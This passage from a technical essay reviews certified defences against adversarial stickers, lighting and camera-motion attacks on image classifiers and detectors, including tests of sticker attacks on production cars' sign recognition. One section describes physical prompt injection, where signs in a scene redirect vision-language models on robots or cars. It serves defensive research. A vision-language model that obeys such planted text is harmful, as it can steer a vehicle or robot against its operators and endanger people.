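A single network can also be trained for patches of varying size, aspect ratio and location, as in BagCert, a voting defence introduced in *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2021). On CIFAR-10, BagCert certified 60% of images against 5 × 5 pixel patches. In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) tested their bound-propagation defence on several patch shapes and found that its robustness transferred surprisingly well between them.

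### Two stickers

An attacker who can put up one sticker can usually put up two. PatchCleanser then needs a pair of masks to hide both, and a certificate requires the right label under every combination of two pairs. With 36 masks, the number of different combinations of up to four masks is

36 + 630 + 7,140 + 58,905 = 66,711,

about 100 times the 666 combinations for one patch. At 190 images per second, certifying ImageNet's validation images would take about 200 days instead of two. On the road, the first round alone would need 666 forward passes instead of 36, or about 3.5 seconds.

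The network also has to recognise images with more of their content missing. For one 2% patch, each mask is 64 pixels wide, and two masks hide at most 16% of the image. For two 1% patches, each mask is 55 pixels wide, but four of them can hide 24%.

The table compares one patch with two patches that have the same total area. The PatchCleanser figures are certified accuracy on 500 images from each dataset, and the ObjectSeeker figures are certified recall. ImageNette is an easier, ten-class subset of ImageNet.

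| Defence and dataset | One patch | Two patches |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser, ImageNette | 95.6% | 89.2% |
| PatchCleanser, CIFAR-10 | 91.2% | 76.6% |
| PatchCleanser, ImageNet | 63.2% | 45.8% |
| ObjectSeeker, VOC, far patches | 58.9% | 51.7% |
| ObjectSeeker, VOC, close patches | 46.7% | 24.6% |
| ObjectSeeker, VOC, patches over the object | 18.0% | 5.1% |

ObjectSeeker's two-patch figures aren't quite certified. An image of 1,000 × 600 pixels has more than 10¹¹ pairs of patch positions, so Xiang and colleagues checked only one pair in 2,500, on 200 images. An object may pass for every pair they checked and fail for one they skipped, so the true certified recall could be lower.

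A slightly larger declared patch could close these gaps. Checking one pair in 2,500 means checking one position in 50 for each patch, or about every seventh pixel in each direction if the positions form a grid. Each patch is about 55 pixels wide, so it fits inside a 61-pixel patch at one of the grid positions. Checking the larger patches on the grid would therefore prove the result for all positions of the smaller ones.

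Voting defences handle a second patch without extra forward passes, because each patch only adds to the number of votes the attacker can change. In the earlier example with 17-pixel windows, two 22-pixel patches have slightly less total area than one 32-pixel patch but touch up to 50 windows instead of 36. The required lead therefore rises from more than 72 votes to more than 100.

Xiang and colleagues found in their 2023 survey that few defences had shown useful certificates outside the standard setting. They list ViP, PatchCleanser and ObjectSeeker for two patches, and ScaleCert, PatchVeto, PatchGuard, PatchCleanser and ObjectSeeker for patches covering more than 10% of the pixels.

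### Past the edge of the sticker

The attack set allows changes only to pixels inside the patch, but in a camera image the patch can also affect pixels around it. The lens blurs the patch's edge. Resizing the frame mixes several old pixels into each new one, so pixels along the edge combine the patch with its surroundings. JPEG compresses pixels together in blocks of at least 8 × 8, so a change in one corner of a block can affect the rest of it.

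Motion can spread the sticker's influence over more pixels. At 35 miles per hour, a car moves about 16 centimetres during a 10-millisecond exposure. In that time, a sticker 10 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side shifts by about 5 pixels in the example camera's image.

A patch that affects even one pixel more than assumed can invalidate PatchCleanser's proof. For a 32-pixel patch, the first mask along each axis covers pixels 0 to 63, and the second starts at pixel 33. The first mask covers a patch on pixels 32 to 63. But if blur spreads the patch's effect to pixel 64, the first mask misses that pixel and the second misses pixel 32, so no mask hides everything the attacker changed.

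If the patch's influence extends at most a known distance of e pixels beyond each edge, the defender can restore the proof by adding a margin and declaring a patch of side p + 2e instead of p. With p = 32 and e = 3, the declared side is 38 pixels, and PatchCleanser's formulas increase the side of each of the 36 masks from 64 to 69 pixels. Each mask then hides 9.5% of the image instead of 8.2%. The proof needs no other change, because it requires only that at least one mask hides every pixel the attacker can influence.

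The defender has to measure this margin in the image that the network receives, because resizing changes the blur. Shrinking a frame usually reduces it, and enlarging a crop increases it. At 15 metres, the 75-centimetre sign is 50 pixels wide in the example camera. Enlarging the sign to 224 pixels widens a 2-pixel blur to about 9 pixels. With that margin on each side, the sticker's region grows from 90 to 108 pixels wide and fills 23% of the crop instead of 16%. For a sign classifier, the margin therefore matters most when the sign is far away.

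No margin around the patch is wide enough if the sticker changes pixels across the whole frame. A very bright sticker can do this by scattering light inside the lens or by making the camera shorten its exposure, which darkens everything else. The attacked and clean images then still differ after the patch is masked, so the defender would also have to prove that the masked predictions withstand small changes to the rest of the image.

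### One print for every frame

A real attacker can't choose a new pattern for every frame, as the attacker in the proof can. A single print has to work at both 30 and 120 pixels, in changing light, with colours a printer can reproduce. Xiang and colleagues didn't model printing or lighting in ObjectSeeker, and they describe its certification as over-conservative against physical attacks.

This makes certified figures pessimistic, but current masking defences can't benefit from a narrower set of patterns, because their proofs ignore the patch's content.

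If ink and light keep every colour value in the patch between 0.1 and 0.9, bound propagation could start there with intervals 20% narrower than the usual [0, 1]. The defender would have to show that this limit holds for every relevant printer, lamp and camera setting, and the later layers might still widen the bounds too much to certify the prediction.

It might help more to use the fact that the same printed patch has to work in every frame, because a pattern that fools the model at 10 metres may fail at 5. But the proof would then have to cover the car's whole approach and account for how its motion links the patch's position and size across frames.

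### Printed patches in photographs

Tests with printed patches show how much of an attack's effect remains after the patch is printed and photographed. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* reports tests on 540 phone-camera frames of people with 30 types of printed patch, taken at distances of up to 9 metres, at five light levels and from different angles. The attacks weakened with distance, and the detector's AP for people rose from about 60% at the nearest distance to 85% at 9 metres. Brighter light weakened the attacks and helped the defences. The defences did worst when the patch was within about 30 degrees of facing the camera directly, where AP was 30–50% lower than at other angles.

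Defences that did well on digital images didn't always do well on photographs. PAD, which finds and removes patches, was among the best on digital images, but many others did better on the photographs because PAD often mistook people for patches.

Tests with a phone at up to 9 metres are weak evidence about a car, which may need 20 metres to brake. CertVLA's trial on a real robot arm tested a certified defence against a physical patch, but the trial was small.

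The benchmark also tests DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker on digital images with one or two patches. With the YOLOv3 detector, ObjectSeeker's AP under attack was 69.2% with one patch and 68.9% with two. NutNet, an uncertified defence, scored 87.4% and 84.0%. The second patch hardly affected ObjectSeeker's AP, although adding a second patch had greatly reduced certified recall in the earlier test. These results are compatible because the benchmark's attack wasn't designed to exploit ObjectSeeker's masks, while a certificate has to cover attacks that are. For the same reason, NutNet's higher AP doesn't show that it would do better against an attacker who knows the defence.

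### Four production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether stickers from published attacks hide signs from four commercial car models, made by popular brands in 2023 and 2024. The cars' networks were secret, so the researchers optimised three attacks, RP₂, SIB and FTE, against two public detectors and printed the results. They drove past each sign at 5 miles per hour on a rooftop car park in bright sunshine.

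Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limit signs. With three attacks and two public detectors, this gave 30 combinations, each tested three times. The sticker never hid the sign in 28 combinations and hid it every time in the other two, both of which targeted the same car's stop-sign function. The overall success rate was 6.7%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% when they transferred the attacks to other models.

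The result doesn't show that the cars are robust. An attack that works 60% of the time has about a 6% chance of failing three times in a row. The attackers also knew less about the target network than a certificate allows for.

Wang and colleagues found a possible explanation for the low success rate. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars kept the sign's type and location in memory until they had passed that place, much longer than an ordinary tracker would. A sticker that hides a sign from such a car has to work during the entire approach, because one brief detection is enough for the car to store the sign.

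This memory can't explain the whole pattern, because the car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function, while both successful attacks were against a car that had it. The low speed may also have made the attacks look weaker than they would be in traffic. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 miles per hour but less than four seconds at 30, so the slow car has far more chances to detect the sign once and remember it.

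To estimate the effect at normal speeds, Wang and colleagues divided the approach into stretches just long enough for the car to store a sign in memory. They multiplied the attack's success rates across the stretches to estimate the chance that a sign stays hidden throughout. With five stretches and a success rate of 50% in each, the sign stays hidden about 3% of the time. An attack that makes the car detect a nonexistent sign has to succeed in only one stretch, which happens about 97% of the time. This calculation treats the stretches as independent. If the sticker worked either in all five or in none, both figures would be 50%.

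They then applied the estimate to printed stop-sign attacks on detectors the attacker had full knowledge of. The table shows how often each attack hid the sign at each distance, and the estimated chance of hiding it throughout an approach at 25 to 35 miles per hour.

| Attack | 0–5 m | 5–10 m | 10–15 m | 15–20 m | 20–25 m | 25–30 m | Whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 41.8% | 10.0% | 23.8% | 65.4% | 99.9% | 100% | 6.6% |
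| SIB | 84.6% | 56.6% | 82.0% | 99.2% | 100% | 100% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 88.9% | 57.1% | 13.6% | 3.1% | 47.8% | 74.5% | 5.2% |

RP₂ and SIB worked best at the greatest distances, unlike the patches photographed on people. Beyond 25 metres, a 30-centimetre sticker would span at most 12 pixels in the example camera, so a patch can be highly effective even when it fills very little of the frame. One likely reason is that the sign also looks small at that distance and is easier to miss.

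For a car with this kind of memory, a certified detector would not have to guarantee that it detects the sign in every frame. One certified stretch long enough for the car to memorise the sign would prevent a hiding attack, and it could come well before the sticker outgrows the declared patch. A guarantee against invented signs is harder because it has to hold throughout the approach, including the last few metres, where the patch is largest. SIB's estimated success rates show the same asymmetry. Against known detectors, its hiding attack succeeded over the whole approach 45.1% of the time, compared with 87.6% for its attack that invents a sign.

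Premise 4 can therefore hold for a single sticker if the defender declares its largest size in the image the network receives and adds a margin for blur. The limit on the number of stickers is harder to justify, because an attacker can easily add a second. Certifying PatchCleanser against two stickers takes about 100 times as many masked images as certifying it against one.

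## Physical attacks that are not a bounded patch

*Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) defends the patch model by arguing that patches capture the essence of adversarial glasses, graffiti and clothing. This is roughly right for graffiti, but an attacker can also change the light, the lens or the viewpoint, and these changes aren't confined to one small square. The table sorts such attacks by their effect on the image and shows which assumption behind patch certificates each one breaks.

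| Attack | Effect on the image | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Texture or clothing | New colours on most of an object's visible surface | Enough of the object stays visible |
| Projected light or shadow | Lighter or darker colours over an area of any size | The changed region is small |
| Sticker on the lens | A blurred tint over much of every frame | Pixels outside a small region keep their values |
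| Interference with the sensor | Stripes, blur or noise across the frame | Pixels outside a small region keep their values |
| Changed viewpoint | Nearly every part of the scene moves | The clean image x stays the same |
| Text that a model obeys | New pixels in a small region | The correct output doesn't depend on that region |

### Textures and clothing

Eykholt and colleagues covered a whole stop sign with a poster. The poster fills nearly the entire crop that a sign classifier receives, so it falls outside any threat model limited to small patches. Allowing for larger patches wouldn't help a masking defence, because a mask that hides the poster also hides the sign.

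Clothing, such as the printed T-shirt that caused collisions in the simulations by Wang, Luo and colleagues, can count as a bounded patch when the wearer is far enough away. A shirt 50 centimetres wide and 70 long fits inside a square covering 2% of the example camera's frame once the wearer is more than about 5.2 metres away. The attack is then inside the declared set, and premise 4 holds. But few pedestrians are likely to have a certificate against a patch that covers most of their body, since ObjectSeeker's certified recall is already low for much smaller patches over the object.

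Changing an object's texture leaves its outline intact. A certificate could therefore cover every possible colouring of the surface with the outline fixed, but the detector would then have to recognise people by their outline alone.

### Light, lenses and sensors

A patch certificate covers an attack by lamp or projector that changes only a small region of the image, because the proof allows any pixel values in that region. The certificate does not apply if the light falls on most of the scene or a shadow crosses a whole sign.

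A translucent sticker on the lens mixes its own colour c into the image:

x′ = (1 − a)·x + a·c,

where a is the sticker's opacity at each pixel, from 0 to 1. For an ordinary patch, a is 1 inside the square and 0 outside. A sticker on the lens is far out of focus, so a fades gradually and can stay above 0 across much of the frame. No small mask removes it. It also stays in the same place in the frame while the car moves, so it can affect every sign along the road. On the other hand, the attacker has to reach the camera.

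An attacker can interfere with the sensor without placing any object in the scene. Flickering light can leave stripes in the image if the camera reads it row by row, and vibration can blur the whole frame.

Simple digital changes to an image can greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy, even when the attacker chooses only one number. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) tested an undefended ImageNet classifier with 74.4% clean accuracy. Accuracy fell to 18.4% under brightness shifts of up to 40%, to 8.2% under blur with a kernel radius of up to 6 pixels, and to 37.0% under rotation of up to 30 degrees. These changes were uniform across the image, so they only approximate the effects of a lamp, a dirty lens or a tilted sign.

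### Words that a robot obeys

Some robots plan their actions with a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. Such a model may treat writing in the scene as an instruction. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that the attacker then doesn't need access to the robot's text input. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested misleading signs on models for drone landing, driving and aerial tracking, and on a real robotic vehicle.

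Written attacks usually fit inside a patch, so a defence can mask them. *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon, Muthugala et al., 2026) tested 20 of them on a robot that sorts objects. Masking all text was 100% effective, while instructing the model to ignore such text was 75–100% effective, depending on the model. Masking all text suits a robot that doesn't need to read, but not a car, which has to obey signs such as "Road closed".

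*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue et al., 2026) illustrates the problem with three signs that all read "TURN RIGHT". One guides the car around a roadblock, one is irrelevant to its route, and one sends it over a cliff. It is unclear what the correct output O(x) is for such an image.

Suppose an attacker puts up an exact copy of a real "Road closed" sign on an open road. The car should drive on, but the image is identical to one of a closed road, where it should stop, so no model can be right in both cases. A defence that certifies the open road against every patch the size of the sign must therefore also ignore the real sign.

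The conflict arises because the correct action depends on who put up the sign, which the pixels don't show. The car needs other evidence, such as a map or a message from the road authority. A designer could also exclude official-looking signs from the attack set, but then the certificate wouldn't cover a forged one.

Chang and colleagues found the same conflict. On an image-editing agent using GPT-4o, a filter that removed all embedded instructions cut the success rate of misleading text to 0%, but the agent also stopped following helpful text. Their defence instead uses three model calls to list the text in the image, judge whether to follow it, and plan the action. With this defence, misleading instructions succeeded at most 5.3% of the time across seven styles of text, and the agent followed helpful ones 81–100% of the time. They also tried a few street photographs. The undefended model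 turned right because of a billboard and drove past a "Road Closed" sign, while the defended one acted correctly in both cases.

These results are empirical. Chang and colleagues also derive a guarantee from randomized smoothing, but it covers bounded noise and doesn't limit what an attacker can write. The second call still takes the attacker's words as input, and text claiming that the task was already complete remained a threat.

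### Noise on one parameter

Changes in lighting and geometry are easier to certify when a few numbers describe them. Li and colleagues write a transformation of an image x as φ(x, α), where the attacker chooses only the parameter α. For brightness, α is a number b that the attacker adds to every colour value. Their defence adds random noise to this parameter instead of to each pixel separately. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) introduced this approach for geometric changes.

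Two brightness shifts in a row are equivalent to one:

φ(φ(x, α), β) = φ(x, α + β).

An attack therefore only moves the centre of the noise, so the earlier smoothing proof applies in one dimension. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation τ and the winning share is at least p, the label does not change for any shift smaller than τ·Φ⁻¹(p). For τ = 0.4 and p = 0.9, that bound is about 0.51, or about half the range from black to white.

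Noise on individual pixels couldn't certify a brightness shift of 0.4. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, and shifting each of them by 0.4 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 155. With 100,000 noisy copies, ordinary smoothing can certify a radius of at most about 3.8σ, so σ would have to be about 41 times the range from black to white, which would make the image unrecognisable. Random brightness shifts change all the pixels together, so the objects usually remain visible.

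The best noise depends on the transformation. A blur parameter can't be negative, so Li and colleagues can use exponential noise, which takes only positive values. When the classifier returns the same class for 99% of noisy inputs, exponential noise certifies changes of up to 3.9 standard deviations, compared with 2.3 for Gaussian noise.

Rotation needs another step because each rotation interpolates between pixels, so rotating an image by 15 degrees twice doesn't give exactly the same pixels as rotating it once by 30 degrees. Li and colleagues therefore rotate the image to many closely spaced angles and certify an ℓ2 ball around each result. They then bound how far the image at any angle in between can be from the nearest of these images. If this distance is always smaller than the certified radius, the balls cover the whole range of angles.

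Sampling works here because one parameter has a small range to cover. If 100 values per parameter were enough, one parameter would need 100 samples and six would need 10¹². Even a small patch has hundreds of free values, so sampling them this way is infeasible.

The table shows results on 500 ImageNet images. The accuracy under attack is for the undefended network against the stronger of the tested attacks.

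| Change | Range | Undefended, under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | ±40% | 18.4% | 70.0% |
| Brightness and contrast | ±40% each | 0.0% | 61.4% |
| Gaussian blur | Radius up to 6 pixels | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Shift | Up to 100 pixels | 46.2% | 50.0% |
| Rotation | ±30° | 37.0% | 30.4% |
| Scaling | ±30% | 49.8% | 26.4% |
| Rotation and brightness | ±30°, ±20% | 21.2% | 26.8% |

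The gain is large for brightness and blur, but for scaling, the defended network was less accurate than the undefended one under the same attacks (36.4% compared with 49.8%). Its advantage for scaling is the proof, which covers attacks beyond those tested.

The certificates also depend on the exact formula. The brightness formula has no upper limit, but a camera clips values at white, so an overexposed photograph may lie outside the certified set. A shadow over half the sign is also outside it, because the formula changes every pixel equally. *GSmooth* (2022) extends smoothing to pixelation and to defocus, rotational and zoom blur, with lower certified accuracy than for simpler changes.

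### Camera motion

Rotating a flat picture differs from turning a camera or walking around an object. When a camera moves sideways, nearby objects shift further in the image than distant ones. In the example camera, a 10-centimetre move shifts an object 10 metres away by 10 pixels, but one 50 metres away by only 2. A single image doesn't contain these distances, so *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) finds that certificates for 2D deformations don't carry over directly to 3D viewpoint changes and proposes a separate smoothing method for viewpoint parameters.

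Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, avoid the problem by assuming that the object is flat, like a traffic sign or a road marking. A matrix then gives the new position of each point:

H = K(R − t·nᵀ/d)K⁻¹.

K describes the camera, R its rotation and t its movement, while n and d give the direction and distance of the flat surface. If the camera only turns, t is 0 and the distance has no effect, so the formula holds for any scene.

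One method bounds each pixel's value with piecewise-linear functions as the camera moves. It first fits the bounds to sampled camera positions, then uses a Lipschitz constant to calculate how far the true value could fall outside them between samples, and widens them by that amount. A verifier then checks whether any image within the bounds could change the label.

The certified ranges are small. For turns of up to 5 degrees, the program certified 25 of 100 handwritten digits and 7 of 100 CIFAR-10 images. It certified no traffic signs for any of the six kinds of motion tested, although 178 of the 600 checks on signs ran out of time. These networks also lack robustness to simpler attacks. For a network that checks whether a runway is visible, and that was not trained for robustness, the program certified 16% of images for movements of 10 centimetres and 1% for turns of 1 degree. The bounds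 may include images that no camera movement can produce, so a failed check doesn't always mean the network would fail.

The alternative to assuming a flat object is to measure the scene. *Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations* (Hu, 2023) reports about 80% certified accuracy, but Durand and colleagues note that the method needs a 3D point cloud of the scene. *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* argues that smoothing can issue false certificates and proposes deterministic bounds, which are harder to compute over a useful range. One camera-motion benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) uses images of 32 × 56 pixels and example ranges of 0.01 mm and 0.00025°. For detectors that combine sensors, *COMMIT* (2024) certifies detection and IoU when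 a vehicle turns or moves along the road.

### A sticker at dusk

An attacker can combine a patch with a change in lighting, for example by putting up a sticker and waiting for dusk. Separate certificates for patches and for brightness changes don't cover this combination, because the first applies only to the image in its original light and the second only to an image without a sticker.

Suppose the label "stop" leads by 100 votes in a voting defence. If dim light can reduce the lead by at most 60 votes and a patch by at most 72, neither alone can change the label. Together they could reduce the lead by up to 132 votes, which could change the label.

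A joint certificate has to cover every image of the form

x′ = (1 − P)·φ(x, α) + P·x″,

for every allowed region P, parameter α and patch content x″. Li and colleagues certify some combinations, including rotation, brightness and ℓ2 noise together. The noise can have a norm of only 0.05, which is about 13 brightness steps in a single colour value. None of the methods above certifies a transformation together with a patch.

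It looks possible to certify a model against a patch and a brightness change together by combining the proofs behind randomized smoothing and PatchCleanser. The defender would make many copies of the image with random brightness shifts, apply the same PatchCleanser masks to each copy, and take the most frequent label for each mask or pair of masks. A brightness shift doesn't move the patch, so a mask that covers the patch still hides all of it. If smoothing certifies the correct label under every pair of masks for the whole brightness range, PatchCleanser's argument applies at each brightness in that range.

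At 190 images per second, certifying one image with 1,000 copies of each of the 666 masked versions would take about an hour. On the road, 36 masks with 50 copies each would still take more than nine seconds. The failure probabilities of all 666 tests would also add up, so each test would need a much stricter limit on its own failure probability. Rotation and blur are harder to include because random rotation moves the patch and blur spreads it beyond its edge.

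### Larger attack sets or physical models

Researchers can respond to these gaps by enlarging the attack set or by modelling how the physical world produces the image.

With a larger set, the defender doesn't have to predict the attacker's method. A patch certificate covers a sticker, a screen or a spot of light, provided that it changes only the declared region. This helps because, as Cullen and colleagues point out, an attacker needs only one method that the defender has overlooked. But certified accuracy falls steeply as the declared patch grows, and no defence can recover an object if the attacker controls every pixel that shows it. A set that large also contains many images that no lamp or printed texture could produce.

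A physical model excludes those images. A lamp that changes the whole scene evenly adds one parameter, and camera movement adds six. The defender doesn't need exact measurements, because Ladner and colleagues can use ranges for the camera's settings and the target's dimensions. Their proof still encloses the true pose if the real values lie within those ranges.

However, the certificate is only as reliable as the physical model. Durand and colleagues assume that the lens distortion is known, the object is flat and nothing blocks the view. A drop of water on the lens violates the first assumption, and an attacker can look for effects that the model omits. Including more effects adds parameters. A straight shadow needs at least three, for its darkness and the position and angle of its edge. A patterned projection may need hundreds, which removes the advantage over allowing arbitrary pixel changes.

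A mixed set seems more promising for a traffic sign. A few parameters would describe light and camera motion, and the attacker could paint anything inside one patch. Until someone certifies a perception model against such a set, premise 4 fails for a car whose patch certificate has to hold at dusk and in daylight.

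## What a certificate says about an input received in operation

Premise 5 concerns images received in operation, which have no known label and may already contain a patch. It holds only if a certificate computed for such an image (a run-time certificate) still gives the operator useful information.

### Certificates for wrong labels

Cullen and colleagues argue that it gives very little. Their argument has four steps:

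1. Researchers often describe a certificate as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Strictly, it bounds the distance to the nearest image with a different predicted label.
2. The calculation uses neither the true label nor the image's history.
3. A model can therefore certify a wrong label, including one that an attacker caused.
4. A certificate alone doesn't show whether the image is clean or its label correct.

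Suppose a classifier labels 75% of the noisy copies of every image "stop sign". Randomized smoothing then certifies that label for every image, including images of speed limit signs. Attacked images may tend to have smaller certified radii because they often lie near a boundary between classes, but Cullen and colleagues call this a heuristic without theoretical support. In their view, only the absence of a certificate gives an operator reliable information to act on.

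They add that certificates can help an attacker. If an image has a certified radius of 0.5, no smaller change can alter its label, so the attacker can start searching just outside that radius. They therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. Revealing a certificate doesn't weaken the guarantee inside the radius, because the proof already covers attackers who know everything about the model and could compute the certificate themselves.

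One objection is that a partial guarantee is still better than none. Cullen and colleagues reply that the word "guarantee" may lead users to neglect other protection, so that certificates provide more "security theater" than security. They offer no measurements of this effect on users. The four steps are hard to dispute, but the operator can conclude more if the attack has a known limit.

### One patch away in both directions

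Suppose an attacker turned the clean image x into x′ with one allowed patch. Restoring the original pixels in the same region P would turn x′ back into x:

x = (1 − P)·x′ + P·x.

The clean image x is therefore one patch away from the attacked image x′, so it belongs to A(x′). A certificate for x′ guarantees the same label for every image in A(x′), including x. The operator never sees x, but knows that the defended model would have given it the same label. In *MRCert*, Zhou and colleagues credit this argument to Yatsura and colleagues.

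The argument also works for an ℓ2 ball. If the attacker can change an image by at most 0.4 and the received image has a certified radius of 0.5, the clean image lies inside that radius, so the model gives it the same label. But for the attacked image to keep a radius of at least 0.4, the clean one may need a radius of 0.8, because the attack can reduce the radius by up to 0.4. Fewer images meet this stricter requirement. In the ImageNet results for smoothing, doubling the radius from 1.0 to 2.0 roughly halved the share of certified images.

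Some attack sets aren't symmetric. For example, blurring a blurred photograph again doesn't restore the sharp original, and when a camera clips bright colours at white, no later change in brightness can recover the lost information. An operator therefore needs a different argument to apply certificates against these changes to a received image.

Even for patches, the argument shows only that the model gives x and x′ the same label, which may be wrong for both. In *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether an ImageNet classifier gave the same label to a clean image with and without each mask from a covering set. About 76% of the images passed, and the classifier mislabelled 8.7% of those, which gives a rough indication of how often a model is consistently wrong. A run-time certificate for recovery requires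 agreement under more masks, so the share of wrong labels among certified inputs is probably lower.

The attack may also exceed the declared set. If someone covers a stop sign with a full-size print of a speed limit sign, the model may label the image "speed limit" whatever small patch is added. The image can then have a valid certificate for that label. The certificate doesn't cover the clean stop sign, which differs from the image by more than one small patch.

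### Why the attacked image loses its certificate

PatchCleanser certifies a test image if the network returns the true label under every pair of masks. In operation the true label is unknown, so the obvious substitute is the network's prediction for the unmasked image. *MRCert* proves that this substitute fails whenever a patch on a certified image fools the network.

Suppose the clean image of a stop sign has a certificate, and a sticker changes the model's unmasked prediction to "speed limit". When a mask hides the sticker, the model still predicts "stop sign". This differs from the unmasked prediction, so the attacked image can't have a certificate. PatchCleanser still returns "stop sign", as the clean image's certificate guarantees. But the operator has only the attacked image, so they can't tell that this guarantee applies.

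Setting up PatchCleanser to defend against two patches instead of one lets it recover the label even if someone adds another patch to the attacked image. This doesn't solve the problem, because the certificate still requires all masked predictions to agree with the unmasked one.

Voting defences can certify an attacked image because they only need a large enough lead among the votes. To ensure that the image can still be certified after an attack, the clean image needs twice the usual lead, since the patch may remove half of it. In the earlier example with 17-pixel windows, the lead has to exceed 144 votes instead of 72. These defences also have lower clean accuracy. In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, a voting defence classified 71.4% of clean ImageNet images correctly, and MRCert classified 81.3% correctly.

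### Up to four masks

MRCert uses a different test depending on how many patches the image seems to contain:

1. If every pair of masks gives the same label as the unmasked image, it returns that label. The image is then clean, or has a patch that doesn't fool the network.
2. Otherwise, it looks for one mask whose label stays the same when any two further masks are added. If it finds one, it treats the image as containing one harmful patch and returns that label.
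3. Otherwise, it looks for two different masks whose joint label survives any two further masks, and treats the image as containing two harmful patches.
4. If all these tests fail, it returns the unmasked prediction.

To give a certificate, MRCert requires the label to stay the same under one more mask than in the first two tests. In the first case, every combination of three masks must give the unmasked label. In the second, the label under some first mask must stay the same when any three further masks are added. MRCert gives no certificates in the other two cases.

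A certificate for a received image x′ covers every image one patch away from x′. If x′ already contains the attacker's patch, some of those images contain both that patch and a hypothetical second one. Certifying x′ therefore requires considering two patches, even if the attacker has only one.

This is also why the second test adds two masks instead of one. If the image contains two patches, the first mask might hide neither. One more mask could then hide only one patch, and the other patch might still control the prediction. Two more masks can hide both, so a false label will fail the test under at least one combination if the network recognises the clean image under three masks.

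Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet images with patches 16 pixels wide, about 0.5% of the image. The undefended network classified 14.6% of the attacked images correctly. Among those it misclassified, MRCert returned the correct label with a certificate for 35.1%. PatchCURE certified none of them, as the proof implies. With 32-pixel patches, the network misclassified every attacked image, and MRCert's share fell to 24.8%.

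These figures are for a single attack method, and another attack might lower them. For a guarantee against all allowed patches, the network must give a clean image the same label under every combination of four masks. MRCert then certifies that image and all its patched versions. Of the clean ImageNet images, 38.7% met this condition with the correct label for 16-pixel patches and 15.6% for 32-pixel patches. The 35.1% figure can be lower than 38.7% because it excludes images on which the attack failed. MRCert certified the correct label for 44.2% of all images attacked with 16-pixel patches.

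MRCert certified the correct label for 57.8% of clean images. Up to 42% of clean images therefore have no certificate, so a missing certificate is weak evidence of an attack, although Cullen and colleagues regard it as the only reliable signal.

Computation is a bigger obstacle in operation than in the laboratory. MRCert took 34 hours on one graphics card to certify the 50,000 validation images, or about 2.4 seconds each. Zhou and colleagues point out that other defences take 38 to 41 hours, but those defences compute their certificates before the car is on the road. A run-time certificate requires this computation for every image received. In 2.4 seconds, a camera running at 30 frames per second delivers 73 frames, and a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 34 metres.

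MRCert's four-mask condition is also hard to meet for larger patches. It is the same as PatchCURE's condition for two patches, which no image met for patches of 48 pixels or more. In the earlier example, a 30-centimetre sticker on a tightly cropped stop sign was about 90 pixels wide.

Other perception tasks need further work. In object detection, ObjectSeeker's certificate uses the object's true bounding box, which an operator doesn't have. In segmentation, a patch can change two of the five votes in Demasked Smoothing's recovery method, and the remaining lead of one vote is too small for a run-time certificate. With nine masked versions of the image, a pixel that had all nine votes would keep at least seven after one patch. Another patch could change two more, leaving a majority of five to four. But each version would show only about a ninth of the image.

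For classification, premise 5 therefore holds for some images and small patches, as long as the attack stays within the declared set. On current evidence, it doesn't yet hold at the speed a car needs.

### Alerts when nobody is attacking

Certified attack detection needs fewer masks, but its alerts are hard to interpret. The simplest version raises an alert if any masked prediction differs from the unmasked one. When Zhou and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with a 32-pixel patch, it raised alerts on 16.0% of the clean images that the network classified correctly and on about 24% of all clean images. Their results on German traffic signs imply false alerts for about 24% of the correctly classified images.

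An alert is weak evidence of an attack when attacks are rare and many clean images also raise alerts. Suppose one image in 10,000 contains a patch and every patched image raises an alert. If 24% of clean images also raise one, only about one alert in 2,400 comes from an attack.

The absence of an alert doesn't prove that the label is right. If the clean image has no certificate, a patched version may get a wrong label without raising an alert. An attacker can also use a patch to remove an existing alert. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the network misreads a cliff warning sign as "no limit". The clean image raises an alert, but a patch could make the masked predictions agree on the wrong label.

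If the attack lies within the declared set, one of the masks hides the patch. If there is also no alert, the operator learns that the network gives the returned label to the clean image with the same mask applied.

HiCert, the method in the same paper, also uses the network's confidence. It raises an alert if any masked prediction differs from the unmasked one or has confidence below a threshold τ. It certifies a clean image if every masked prediction is correct or has confidence below τ.

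The proof uses the fact that the mask hiding the patch gives the same prediction for the clean and attacked images. If that prediction is correct, it raises an alert because it differs from the attacker's wrong label, and if it is wrong, it raises an alert because its confidence is below τ. HiCert can therefore certify images for which some masks lead to a wrong label, and even images that the network misclassifies without a patch.

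The table shows the results for a 32-pixel patch on ImageNet. The network's clean accuracy is 82.5%.

| Defence | Certified accuracy | False alerts on correctly classified images | Wrong labels among images without an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between masks | 69.3% | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.5 | 77.9% | 25.6% | 5.7% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.8 | 82.0% | 48.6% | 2.5% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.9 | 82.4% | 83.4% | 1.4% |

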